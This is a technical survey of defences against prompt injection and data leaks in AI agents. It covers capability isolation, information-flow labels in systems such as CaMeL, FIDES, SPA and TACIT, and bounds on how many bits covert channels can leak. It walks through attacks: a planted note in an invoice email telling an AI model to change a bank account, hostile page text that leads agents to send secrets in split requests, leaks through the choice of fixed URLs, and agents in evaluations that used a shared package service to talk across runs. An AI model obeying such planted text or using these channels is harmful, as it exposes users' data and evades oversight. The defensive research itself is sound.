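Indirect paths become hard to spot as the number of programs grows. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built an accounts team of five agents that read supplier email, check invoices, approve payments, make payments and coordinate the work. Each agent and tool runs in its own isolated domain, and the kernel blocks any call that an agent has no capability for. The grants cannot change after the system starts, so Alhindi could calculate in advance where text might travel.

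The calculation extends Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted input (U), it can reach private data (P), or it can change something or send information out (C). Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. F(a) is the set of functions that agent a can call. The team breaks the rule if

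∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) carries C.

Untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent able to act. All five agents followed the rule when Alhindi checked them individually, but four broke it as members of the team because text from the email agent could reach them.

Alhindi tested the prediction with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple parser that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. The experiment used one team, one email and one model, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the path the parser removed does not depend on the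 model.

A similar check for leaks would test whether any program in R(P) holds an outlet that its user has not approved for that data. In the split contract task, R(P) contains the reader but not the fetcher, so `site` is out of reach. Alhindi's agents communicate over links with a separate memory region for each direction. A two-way link of that kind between the reader and the fetcher would put the fetcher in R(P), and the contract task would fail the check.

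### When one program needs both

Some tasks require using the secret to decide what to send through the outlet. For example, the reader might have to look up the law a contract cites, so its request depends on the contract. If the site is small, the fetcher can copy all of it beforehand and the reader can choose pages from the copy. This is impractical for a large site or a search engine. Another option is to let the reader send only the number of a law, much as Alhindi's parser passes on only a few fields. This narrows the channel, but the choice of number can still carry a message.

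Alhindi's second experiment shows how often such overlaps occur in a benchmark. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants hostile instructions in the data that its tools return. Alhindi ran 249 attack cases three times each. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held every function, and 7% of the time when it held only the functions used in the benchmark's own solution to the task. The 7% figure is close to the best that such grants can achieve, because a real author would rarely know so exactly what a task needs. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 68% with every function to 58% with the restricted set. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 such tasks, the test could easily have missed a real drop.

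Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed. With full access, the script could carry out 248 attacks. The kernel stopped 181 of them, and the other 67 succeeded. In both tests, every successful attack used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of those that fooled the model, the agent sent money to the attacker with `send_money`, which it held to pay a bill. Removing the function would also have blocked the payment that the user wanted.

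Splitting also treats all the data in a program alike. Once the reader has opened a contract, the host has to assume that any text the reader produces, even a page address the user typed, may contain part of the contract. To let the address through while blocking the contract, the host needs to track where each value came from, which it can do by labeling the data.

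## Tracking confidential data with labels and pure functions

Suppose the user types the address of a tenancy law and asks how the lease differs from it. One program holds both `contracts` and `site`. It is allowed to send the typed address to the legal site, but not the text of the lease. Both are strings, so `site.get` accepts either. Information-flow control distinguishes them by checking each value's label before the program sends it.

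Agent runtimes track confidential data in two ways. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, attach labels to values and check them while the agent works. TACIT, built by Odersky and colleagues, wraps secrets in a special type, and the compiler rejects code that would leak them before it runs.

### Labels and joins

A label records how confidential a value is, or how far a program can trust it. The simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". A more useful label lists who may read the value. When a program combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, which is the least strict label that respects both. For lists of readers, the join is the intersection:

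```js
// lease.txt      readers: user, model provider
// guarantor.txt  readers: user, landlord
const both = contracts.read('lease.txt') + contracts.read('guarantor.txt');
// both           readers: user
summarise(both);  // blocked: the provider may not read the guarantor's letter
```

In symbols, a ⊔ b is the join of labels a and b, and a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b. Trust labels work the same way, so anything a program computes from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

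### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, the program copies secret data or computes a new value from it. Joins are enough to catch this:

```js
const query = '/search?q=' + text;  // query takes the lease's label
site.get(query);                    // blocked: the operator is not a reader
```

In an implicit flow, the secret decides what the program does:

```js
if (text.includes('exclusive')) site.get('/news');
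```

The address is a public constant, but the site's operator learns from the visit that the word is in the lease. To catch this leak, a system keeps a program-counter label, the join of the labels on every condition that led to the current step. Inside this branch, the program-counter label includes the lease's label, so the system blocks the request.

A branch that does not run can leak too:

```js
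let absent = true, found = true;
if (text.includes('exclusive')) absent = false;
if (absent) found = false;
if (found) site.get('/news');
```

If the word is present, the first branch makes `absent` false and secret. The second branch does not run, so `found` stays true and public, and the request goes out. If the word is missing, `absent` stays true and public, the second branch makes `found` false, and no request goes out. Either way, `found` reveals the secret while its label remains public. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in CaMeL, which raises a variable's label only in branches that run.

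One remedy is to stop the program when a secret branch tries to change a public variable, as `absent = false` does here. Another is to analyse both branches before the program starts.

### Noninterference

Noninterference means that changing the secret inputs changes nothing a given observer can see. Let P(s, p) be everything the observer sees when program P runs on secret input s and public input p. The program satisfies noninterference if

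P(s₁, p) = P(s₂, p) for all s₁, s₂ and p.

```js
// Satisfies it for the site's operator: every lease gives the same request
site.get('/tenancy-act');
report.write(summarise(text));

// Violates it: long and short leases give different requests
site.get(text.length > 5000 ? '/long-leases' : '/short-leases');
```

The first program violates noninterference for the model provider, who receives the lease, so any claim of noninterference has to name its observer.

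Most proofs establish a weaker property, termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. If a monitor stops the program at `absent = false`, anyone who notices learns that the word is present. This kind of leak, through whether a program finishes, is called the termination channel.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Labels inside a program and the split between reader and fetcher both fail if the model that writes the code has already read the secret. Hostile text can also change the code the model writes. CaMeL and FIDES both use the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a planner model chooses the actions without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

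Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs information from a document, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable.
3. Each value carries a label that lists its sources and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls this label a capability, although it gives no access to anything.
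4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the contract task, the plan might look like this. The last line is a leak, included to show the check:

```python
act   = site.get("/tenancy-act")
lease = contracts.read("lease.txt")
notes = ask_quarantined("List the differences.", act, lease)
report.write(notes)
site.get("/search?q=" + notes)
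```

| Value | Sources | Readers | Where the plan sends it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"/tenancy-act"` | User | Anyone | Legal site | Allow |
| `act` | Legal site | Anyone | Quarantined model | Allow |
| `lease` | Contracts folder | User, model provider | Quarantined model | Allow |
| `notes` | User, legal site, contracts folder | User, model provider | Report, which only the user can open | Allow |
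| `"/search?q=" + notes` | User, legal site, contracts folder | User, model provider | Legal site | Deny |

A hostile paragraph in the lease can distort `notes` but cannot add a line to the plan, because the planner wrote the whole plan before the interpreter opened the lease. However, this also means the planner cannot revise the plan in response to results.

FIDES allows that. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, kept the usual agent loop, in which the planner makes a tool call, sees the result and chooses the next call. The conversation has its own label, the join of the labels on its messages. If a result would make that label stricter, FIDES can store the result in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner then has three options:

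- pass the variable to a tool unopened;
- ask the quarantined model a question about it;
- open it and accept a stricter label on the rest of the conversation.

In the contract task, a planner that has not opened the lease can still fetch pages. Once it opens the lease, everything it writes carries the lease's label, and a policy can block any of it from being sent to the site.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues chose this over full noninterference, which they argue would in effect ban every call with publicly visible effects after any call that might read a secret.

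CaMeL tracks branches, but Garby and colleagues found weaknesses in it besides the untaken branch. CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a string template. Its interpreter also runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks the information passed between attempts. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can leak all of it. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but without a formal guarantee.

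*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions, dynamic types and reflection (code that inspects or changes itself) make data flows hard to analyse. The paper recommends a small dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

### SPA and the LLMbda calculus

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use a language of this kind. A plan is a list of steps in JSON, and there are only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. The planner writes the whole plan at once, and a checker works out every label before any tool runs. For a step s that uses values x₁ to xₙ, the label is

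λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where pc is the program-counter label. The checker rejects the plan if a step would send a tool data that is too confidential for it, or not trusted enough.

If a plan branches on the contents of the lease, both branches get the lease's label. So before anything opens the lease, the checker rejects a visit to `/news` in either branch. The trick with `found` is impossible because a plan cannot reassign a variable, and a value set inside a branch disappears when the branch ends.

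A rejection depends on the plan and the labels, not on what the lease contains, so it reveals nothing about the lease. SPA also never gives the planner the reason a plan failed, so the planner can't keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. A tool that fails during execution can still end a run early.

SPA keeps labels on results that it stores for later requests. If the agent reads an invoice on Monday and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it, the planner sees only a description of the stored invoice. The account number keeps its untrusted label, so the checker can reject the payment.

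Garby and colleagues took a more general approach with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can `fork` the conversation to get a temporary copy, and `clear` the copy. It can then build the Dual LLM pattern itself by asking about the lease in the cleared copy and keeping only the labelled answer. Any code the model writes runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

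They proved termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that models write while running, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. Models answer at random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of each result the observer might see. Then

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2,

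where Δ is the statistical distance between the results and d is the probability that a run does not finish. If a program always finishes with one lease and stops 10% of the time with another, the distance is at most 5%. If it always finishes with both, the results have identical probabilities.

The strict rules make retries difficult because an error message from a failed attempt carries the labels of the data involved. Garby and colleagues' test agent, Randori, first tries its code on an artificial copy of its environment, where it can repair the code without touching real data. It then runs the finished program on the real environment.

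### Pure functions in TACIT

In TACIT, the agent writes Scala 3, and the compiler records in each value's type which capabilities the value holds. TACIT does not attach labels to values at run time. A function that takes text and writes it to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function with the type `String -> Unit` is called pure because it holds no capabilities, so it cannot write a file, contact a website or print.

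Secrets arrive inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Agent code can work on the contents only through a method called `map`, which applies a function and wraps the result again. The method accepts only pure functions:

```scala
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

Here is the contract task in this style, inside blocks that grant access to the folder and the legal site:

```scala
val act   = httpGet(lawSite + "/tenancy-act")        // String
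val lease = readClassified("contracts/lease.txt")    // Classified[String]
val notes = chat(lease.map(t => "Compare:\n" + act + "\n" + t))
writeClassified("contracts/notes.txt", notes)        // works
println(notes)                                       // works, see below

lease.map(t => httpGet(lawSite + "/search?q=" + t))  // does not compile
```

The function in the last line uses the network capability, so it is not pure and the compiler rejects the program. If the request is moved outside `map`, as in `httpGet(lawSite + "/search?q=" + lease)`, the program compiles but sends `Classified(****)` in place of the lease, because converting the wrapper to a string produces only that text.

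The same rule handles branches without a program-counter label. Testing the lease for the word "exclusive" gives a `Classified[Boolean]`, but an `if` statement needs a plain `Boolean`. Code can therefore branch on the secret only inside `map`, where it cannot act on the outside world. Exceptions could bypass this restriction, so TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which code can wrap like any other. The time that `map` takes can still leak information.

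In TACIT, an untrusted cloud model writes the code, and a trusted local model, which the code calls through `chat`, reads the secrets. When the program prints `notes`, the user sees the text, but the cloud model sees `Classified(****)`. The value stays wrapped in later turns, so if the user asks how long the notes are, the cloud model can write `notes.map(_.length)` and only the user sees the number.

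The guarantee would fail if code could hide a capability from the compiler. TACIT therefore compiles agent code in a safe mode that forbids unchecked type casts, reflection and similar features. Machine-checked proofs exist for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides its intended guarantees.

### TACIT's leak test

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys (access keys for online services), a database and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain secrets directly or by deception. They ran these 131 trials twice on each model, once with secrets in the wrapper and once with secrets as plain strings.

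| Model | Trials without a leak: plain strings | Trials without a leak: wrapper | Tasks completed: plain strings | Tasks completed: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 100% | 83.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91.6% | 100% | 88.3% | 90.0% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Claude resisted all 120 injections and leaked secrets only when the user deceived it. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The completion figures cover only the 120 ordinary trials. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude completed fewer tasks without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

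Zero leaks in 131 trials would not by itself rule out a leak rate of about 2%. The type rule is stronger evidence because it applies to every program that compiles. The test also checked only for secret content in the agent's output, so it would have missed a signal sent through timing.

The researchers then tested whether writing typed Scala makes agents less capable. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. At most 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests needed another attempt after a compiler error.

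### TACIT and CaMeL on the same benchmark

The most direct comparison of the two designs uses AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday tasks and planted instructions that Alhindi also used. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT with two 2025 models that CaMeL's developers had used, and took CaMeL's figures from its paper. Each system let through one attack in 1,926 trials. TACIT's failure was harmless. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

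| Tasks completed | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack messages | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks in every category, and the gap in office work was nearly 29 points. With Gemini, CaMeL almost always failed the travel tasks. Odersky and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair only for Gemini on the other tasks.

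To block the attacks, the TACIT version of the benchmark wraps untrusted text, such as emails and hotel reviews, in `Classified`, so the cloud model never reads the planted instructions. Although `Classified` was designed to protect secrets, here it serves the same purpose as CaMeL's quarantine.

### Label creep

In label creep, labels become stricter as a program combines data, and eventually they can block legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured it by giving a simple agent one label for its whole conversation. When the agent used GPT-4o and faced no attacks, turning on the checks cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

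FIDES reduces label creep by hiding data with strict labels in variables. With the checks on, it completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. Without them, it completed 65% and 63.8%. Many of the remaining failures therefore came from the model's trouble using variables, not from the policy. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The checks stopped all attacks on both agents, whereas without them 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES.

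Other systems also complete fewer tasks when their checks are on. SPA's checks reduced successful attacks from 4 in 949 to none, but they also reduced completed tasks from 53% to 29%. The checker rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest. But when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, turning on its policies cut completion from 66.7% to 37.5%. These figures are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

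Rules about trust account for most of the blocked tasks. A host that only needs to keep contracts confidential could omit them and block fewer tasks, but a hostile page could then distort the agent's work.

Finer labels help avoid hiding harmless data. FIDES can label the amount and date of a bank transaction as trusted and its description as untrusted. TACIT's banking tools instead put the entire list of transactions in one wrapper, which hides harmless fields as well. Girrens and Wang propose labels for individual fields as a remedy for SPA.

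Another approach is to give the planner the policy for each tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES and must also justify opening a hidden variable. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent without labels, which had to ask before every consequential action.

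### Endorsement and declassification

Some tasks require an exception to the rules. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification deliberately releases confidential data to someone its label excludes.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve ten separate actions. If the user endorses the email first, one decision is enough. Endorsement saves effort, but if the user endorsed the email without reading it carefully, a hostile instruction in it would also become trusted.

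In LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the code. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data cannot weaken the protection of secrets, because the command changes only the trust part of a label. Randori writes its endorsements into the program before it reads any real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, but Randori enforces only some of those policies. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered Randori's rate from 75% to 62.5%.

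Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels did not block these attacks because the program had endorsed the file.

Declassification matters more for the contract task. When the agent has to look up the law that a lease cites, the law's name carries the lease's label, so both designs block the request unless someone authorises releasing the name.

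FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list, and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then accept the answer because an answer in that form can carry only a little information. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor looking at one run cannot tell an intended release from a leak that took the same form. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their tests, so the tests do not show how well such answers work.

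Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each call. TACIT has a `reveal` method that unwraps a secret, but it requires a capability that the agent does not hold. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding checked releases to TACIT's library but have not built them.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a defence for personal assistants that labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. A separate model, which does not see the conversation, compares the protected records with the proposed output and decides whether to allow it. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of protected items across the paper's tests. These rates are low, but a model's judgement does not prove that an output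 is safe.

One of their attacks shows why this judgement is hard. The attacker gives an assistant a list of real and invented facts about someone and asks it to tidy the list, which is an ordinary office task. The assistant writes nothing confidential, but it refuses to delete the real entries, which reveals them to the attacker through an implicit flow.

### Trusted code and external commands

Both designs depend on code that they do not check. In TACIT, a library author can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which lets it use features that agent code may not. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache that remembers the results of a pure function. The cache changes hidden memory, so the compiler would normally reject it, and the author has to verify that nobody can observe the change. If an author marked a function that secretly logs its input, agent code could pass it every contract.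 The researchers cite a formal proof of a similar boundary in Rust as evidence that such modules can be verified.

The `chat` function needs the same care. It contacts a model, but its type lists no capabilities, so agent code can call it inside `map`. This is safe only if the model neither stores the data nor passes it on. If an administrator connected `chat` to a provider that stores prompts, the contracts would leak without a compiler error.

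External commands are a larger gap, because the Scala compiler cannot check a program written in another language. TACIT returns a command's output as a plain string, so a command that prints a classified file returns its contents without the wrapper. A strict mode blocks common file commands such as `cat`. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`, and adding a sandbox. Even these two commands are risky, because `git diff` prints changed lines from any file it tracks and `sbt` runs code from the project's build files, which the agent may be able to edit. The sandbox should therefore block every command from accessing the classified folder.

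A system with runtime labels needs a rule for labeling tool outputs. FIDES uses the join of the labels on the tool's inputs and on everything the tool might read. SPA combines the input labels with a minimum label that the administrator sets for each tool. For a shell command, either rule would give the output the label of every file the command can open. This is safe if the list of files is complete, but it makes label creep worse.

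The original labels must also be right. LLMbda's proof assumes that the tool library labels its sources correctly and checks labels at every outlet. The proof also treats data sources as part of the program, and the tools in the Randori tests were simulations written in LLMbda. A real `contracts` object that gave one lease the wrong list of readers would leak that lease without contradicting the proof.

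### Choosing between labels and types

Type checking finishes before the program reads a secret, so a compiler error depends only on the code. The agent can correct its program and try again without leaking anything, whereas CaMeL's retry loop can leak one bit each time. SPA gets the same benefit by checking labels in advance, but its plans can use only six kinds of step. TACIT's agents can write recursive functions and pass functions to other functions, which CaMeL's form of Python does not allow.

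Odersky and colleagues also argue that runtime labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This is a fair criticism of systems that label only program variables, but it does not apply to FIDES or LLMbda, which label the conversation itself.

Runtime labels are better when permissions vary from one document to the next. A label can list the readers of a single contract, even if the host reads their names only when it opens the file, while TACIT's wrapper distinguishes only classified values from ordinary ones. Labels can also track trust separately from secrecy. LLMbda has a machine-checked proof for the whole language and its interpreter, which TACIT does not yet have.

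Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types, and this tracking is still experimental. A host built on Hardened JavaScript would have to either use TACIT and run agent code in a different language, or add an interpreter that tracks labels.

If every contract in the folder has the same readers, one wrapper is enough, and TACIT's check is simpler. If the readers differ, the host needs labels at run time. The two can also work together, with the compiler keeping contract text inside the wrapper and the trusted library checking each document's list of readers before it releases anything.

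## Limiting what approved outputs can carry

Strict information-flow control would block the contract code from looking up the law that a lease cites. The host can instead allow the request but limit what the request can reveal, for example by offering only 32 fixed pages. The site's operator still sees which pages the code requests, if any, how many, and in what order.

Quantitative information flow, a field of security research, measures such leaks in bits. It is useful when a program has to reveal something to do its job. A password checker, for example, has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possibility.

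### Counting what an observer can tell apart

The host can enforce the restriction with an object that accepts a page number instead of an address:

```js
function limitSite(site, pages, maxRequests) {
  let left = maxRequests;
  return harden({
    get(n) {
      if (!Number.isInteger(n) || n < 0 || n >= pages.length) {
        throw new RangeError('no such page');
      }
      if (left === 0) throw new Error('no requests left');
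      left -= 1;
      return site.get(pages[n]);
    },
  });
}
const lawPages = limitSite(site, thirtyTwoAddresses, 3);
```

Let N be the number of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. A deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, leaks at most

log₂ N bits.

Smith proves in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) that a program with N possible outputs leaks exactly log₂ N bits if all values of the secret are equally likely. For example, a program that outputs the last five bits of a secret number has 32 possible outputs and leaks 5 bits. The limit depends only on the number of possible outputs, so the host can calculate it without reading the agent's code or trusting the model that wrote it.

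A request for one of 32 pages carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Sending a 128-bit access key therefore takes 26 requests, since 25 carry only 125 bits. If the host allows at most three requests, the number of possible sequences is

1 + 32 + 32² + 32³ = 33,825.

The first term counts the run in which the code makes no request, since that is also a signal. The base-2 logarithm of 33,825 is about 15.05, so each run can leak about 15 bits.

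The calculation has to count every outcome the operator can distinguish, including any distinguishable differences in the delay between requests. A report of 1 to 4,096 characters also carries up to 12 bits in its length alone, even to someone who sees only the size of an encrypted file. If one person can see both the site's log and the report's length, the host has to multiply the two counts of outcomes, which brings the total to about 27 bits.

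*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same bound to tool calls. Suppose a gate passes calls that use a declared capability and refuses all others. With D declared capabilities, each call has D + 1 outcomes, so the four capabilities in the contract task give log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per call. This figure covers the capability's name but not the call's arguments. An address with 1,000 freely chosen characters, each from a set of 64, would carry another 6,000 bits. Metere's method also leaves out the text an agent writes to its user, because writing it uses no capability.

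### Secrets that are easy to guess

How well a limit protects a secret depends on how many values the secret could have. If 15 bits of a random 128-bit key leak, 113 bits remain unknown, which is too many for an attacker to search. A four-digit alarm code has only 10,000 possible values, so 33,825 sequences are enough to reveal it in one run.

Some secrets are also easier to guess than their length suggests, because people choose certain values more often. Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, averages over all values and can hide this. Smith starts instead from vulnerability, the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any leak, the vulnerability V(S) of a secret S is the probability of its most likely value. Its min-entropy is

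H∞(S) = −log₂ V(S).

After seeing an output O, the attacker has a better chance on average, written V(S | O). Min-entropy leakage measures the improvement:

leakage = log₂ (V(S | O) / V(S)).

A leak of b bits multiplies the attacker's chance by 2ᵇ. Smith's formula for the new chance is

V(S | O) = Σₒ maxₛ P(o | s) P(s).

Each term in the sum is at most V(S), so N possible outputs can multiply the chance by at most N. The counting bound therefore also holds when some secrets are more likely than others and when the program makes random choices.

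Suppose one alarm code in ten is 1234 and all the others are equally likely. Compared with uniformly random codes, Shannon entropy drops only from 13.3 bits to 12.4, but min-entropy drops to 3.3, because an attacker's first guess now succeeds one time in ten instead of one in 10,000. No output limit can protect a secret this easy to guess. A specification should therefore give the attacker's chance of success after a run, as well as the number of bits.

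Smith compares two programs to show how Shannon entropy can mislead. For a random 128-bit key, the figures are:

| Program | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of guessing the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the whole key if its last three bits are zero, otherwise a fixed message | 16.2 bits | About 125 bits | About 1 in 8 |
| Always publishes the last 17 bits | 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ |

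By Shannon's measure the second program is slightly worse, although the first gives away the entire key one time in eight.

Min-entropy is also limited because it is based on a single guess, while a real attacker may get thousands or may set off an alarm with the first wrong one. Smith accepts that one number cannot describe every threat, and *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* calls the choice between the two measures a long-standing debate.

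### Adding up repeated runs

If an observer can link several runs, the numbers of possible outcomes multiply and the bits add. Eight runs of the contract code can carry about 120 bits of the key, which leaves roughly 200 possible keys. A ninth run is enough to identify the right one. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to learn a secret of H bits as H/ℓ, where ℓ is the average number of bits each query leaks.

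The sum is a worst case, and the real total can be much lower. Smith contrasts testing whether a secret number equals a particular guess with testing whether it is larger. Each yes-or-no answer leaks at most 1 bit, but k equality tests can separate only k + 1 cases, while k size comparisons can separate 2ᵏ. Fourteen size comparisons are enough to find any four-digit code, whereas testing one code at a time could take 9,999 tries. An attacker who controls the program will choose size comparisons, so the host should plan for the full sum.

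A limit that resets with every run therefore gives little protection over time. At 100 runs a day, the three-request cap allows about 1,500 bits a day. The host should keep a running total for each secret and each observer, and block all further requests, even legitimate ones, once the total reaches the limit. Replacing a leaked access key makes the old bits useless, so its total can restart at zero, but this doesn't work for secrets that can't be replaced, such as the price in a signed contract.

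### Leaks through permitted requests

Recent attacks on agents have mostly used requests that the agent was allowed to make. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automatically previews web pages and can send web requests. They placed a secret in the agent's context and had a user ask for a summary of a page with hostile instructions in its title, description, body or link text. They tested 16 combinations of where the instructions appeared, how the page reached the agent and how the secret left, with 30 runs of each.

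The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, its reply to the user looked harmless, so a check of the reply alone would have missed the leak. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the server.

In half of the runs, the agent was told to split the secret across four requests. This made the attack less reliable, and the share of runs that contacted the server fell from 99% to 77%. But it also made the leak harder to spot in any single request. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others. Lan and colleagues report 16% for the first three requests of the split runs, which should be impossible because those three include the first. The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but a filter that checks requests one at a time clearly cannot measure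 how much they carry together.

The experiment then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each. A warning in the agent's instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%, and marking the page text as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved sites stopped every attack because the attacker's site was not on it. That result does not apply to an attacker who can read an approved site's logs. The setup favoured the attacker because it used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view.

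OpenAI checks each link's exact address instead of approving whole sites. Its *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT opens a page automatically only if the address already appears in an independent index of the public web. The index is compiled without access to users' conversations, so an address that the agent builds from private data is unlikely to be in it. If an address is not in the index, the agent looks for a different source or the user sees a warning.

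This rule blocks new addresses but still lets the agent choose among existing ones. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker can assign different meanings to pages already in the index. With 1,000 such pages, each request carries about 10 bits. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports a leak of this kind. Although ChatGPT could open addresses only exactly as given, a researcher extracted data one character at a time through a set of fixed addresses.

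Embrace The Red suggests storing pages that the agent has already fetched, or forbidding repeat visits. Without a cap on requests, code that can visit each of 32 pages at most once can still leak about 119 bits, almost the whole key, through which pages it visits and in what order. If the host also hides the order, the code can still leak 32 bits, one for each page it visits or skips.

An approved destination can also pass information on. Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an office agent that could email its user without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites. Opening such an email sent requests to those sites, and the requests could carry data. The contract report would have the same weakness if it allowed web images.

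Shared services create similar openings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an incident in OpenAI's internal evaluations, where agents ran with some safeguards switched off. The agents had access to a shared service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate between supposedly separate runs and to reach the wider internet.

### Choices that reveal the user's task

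An agent can leak private information through its choices even if nobody has told it to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds a reference link to a page that the agent reads. The link leads to the attacker's site, which offers pages on several topics. The agent picks the topic most useful for its task, and the attacker learns something about that task from the choice, even though the agent sends no private text.

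They first compared six signals, using four topics in each test. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| What the site observes | Tests that produced a signal | Correct readings | Requests per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent requests | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Whether a request arrives | 95.8% | 89.6% | 2.0 |
| How many requests arrive | 90.2% | 73.5% | 3.4 |
| The order of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
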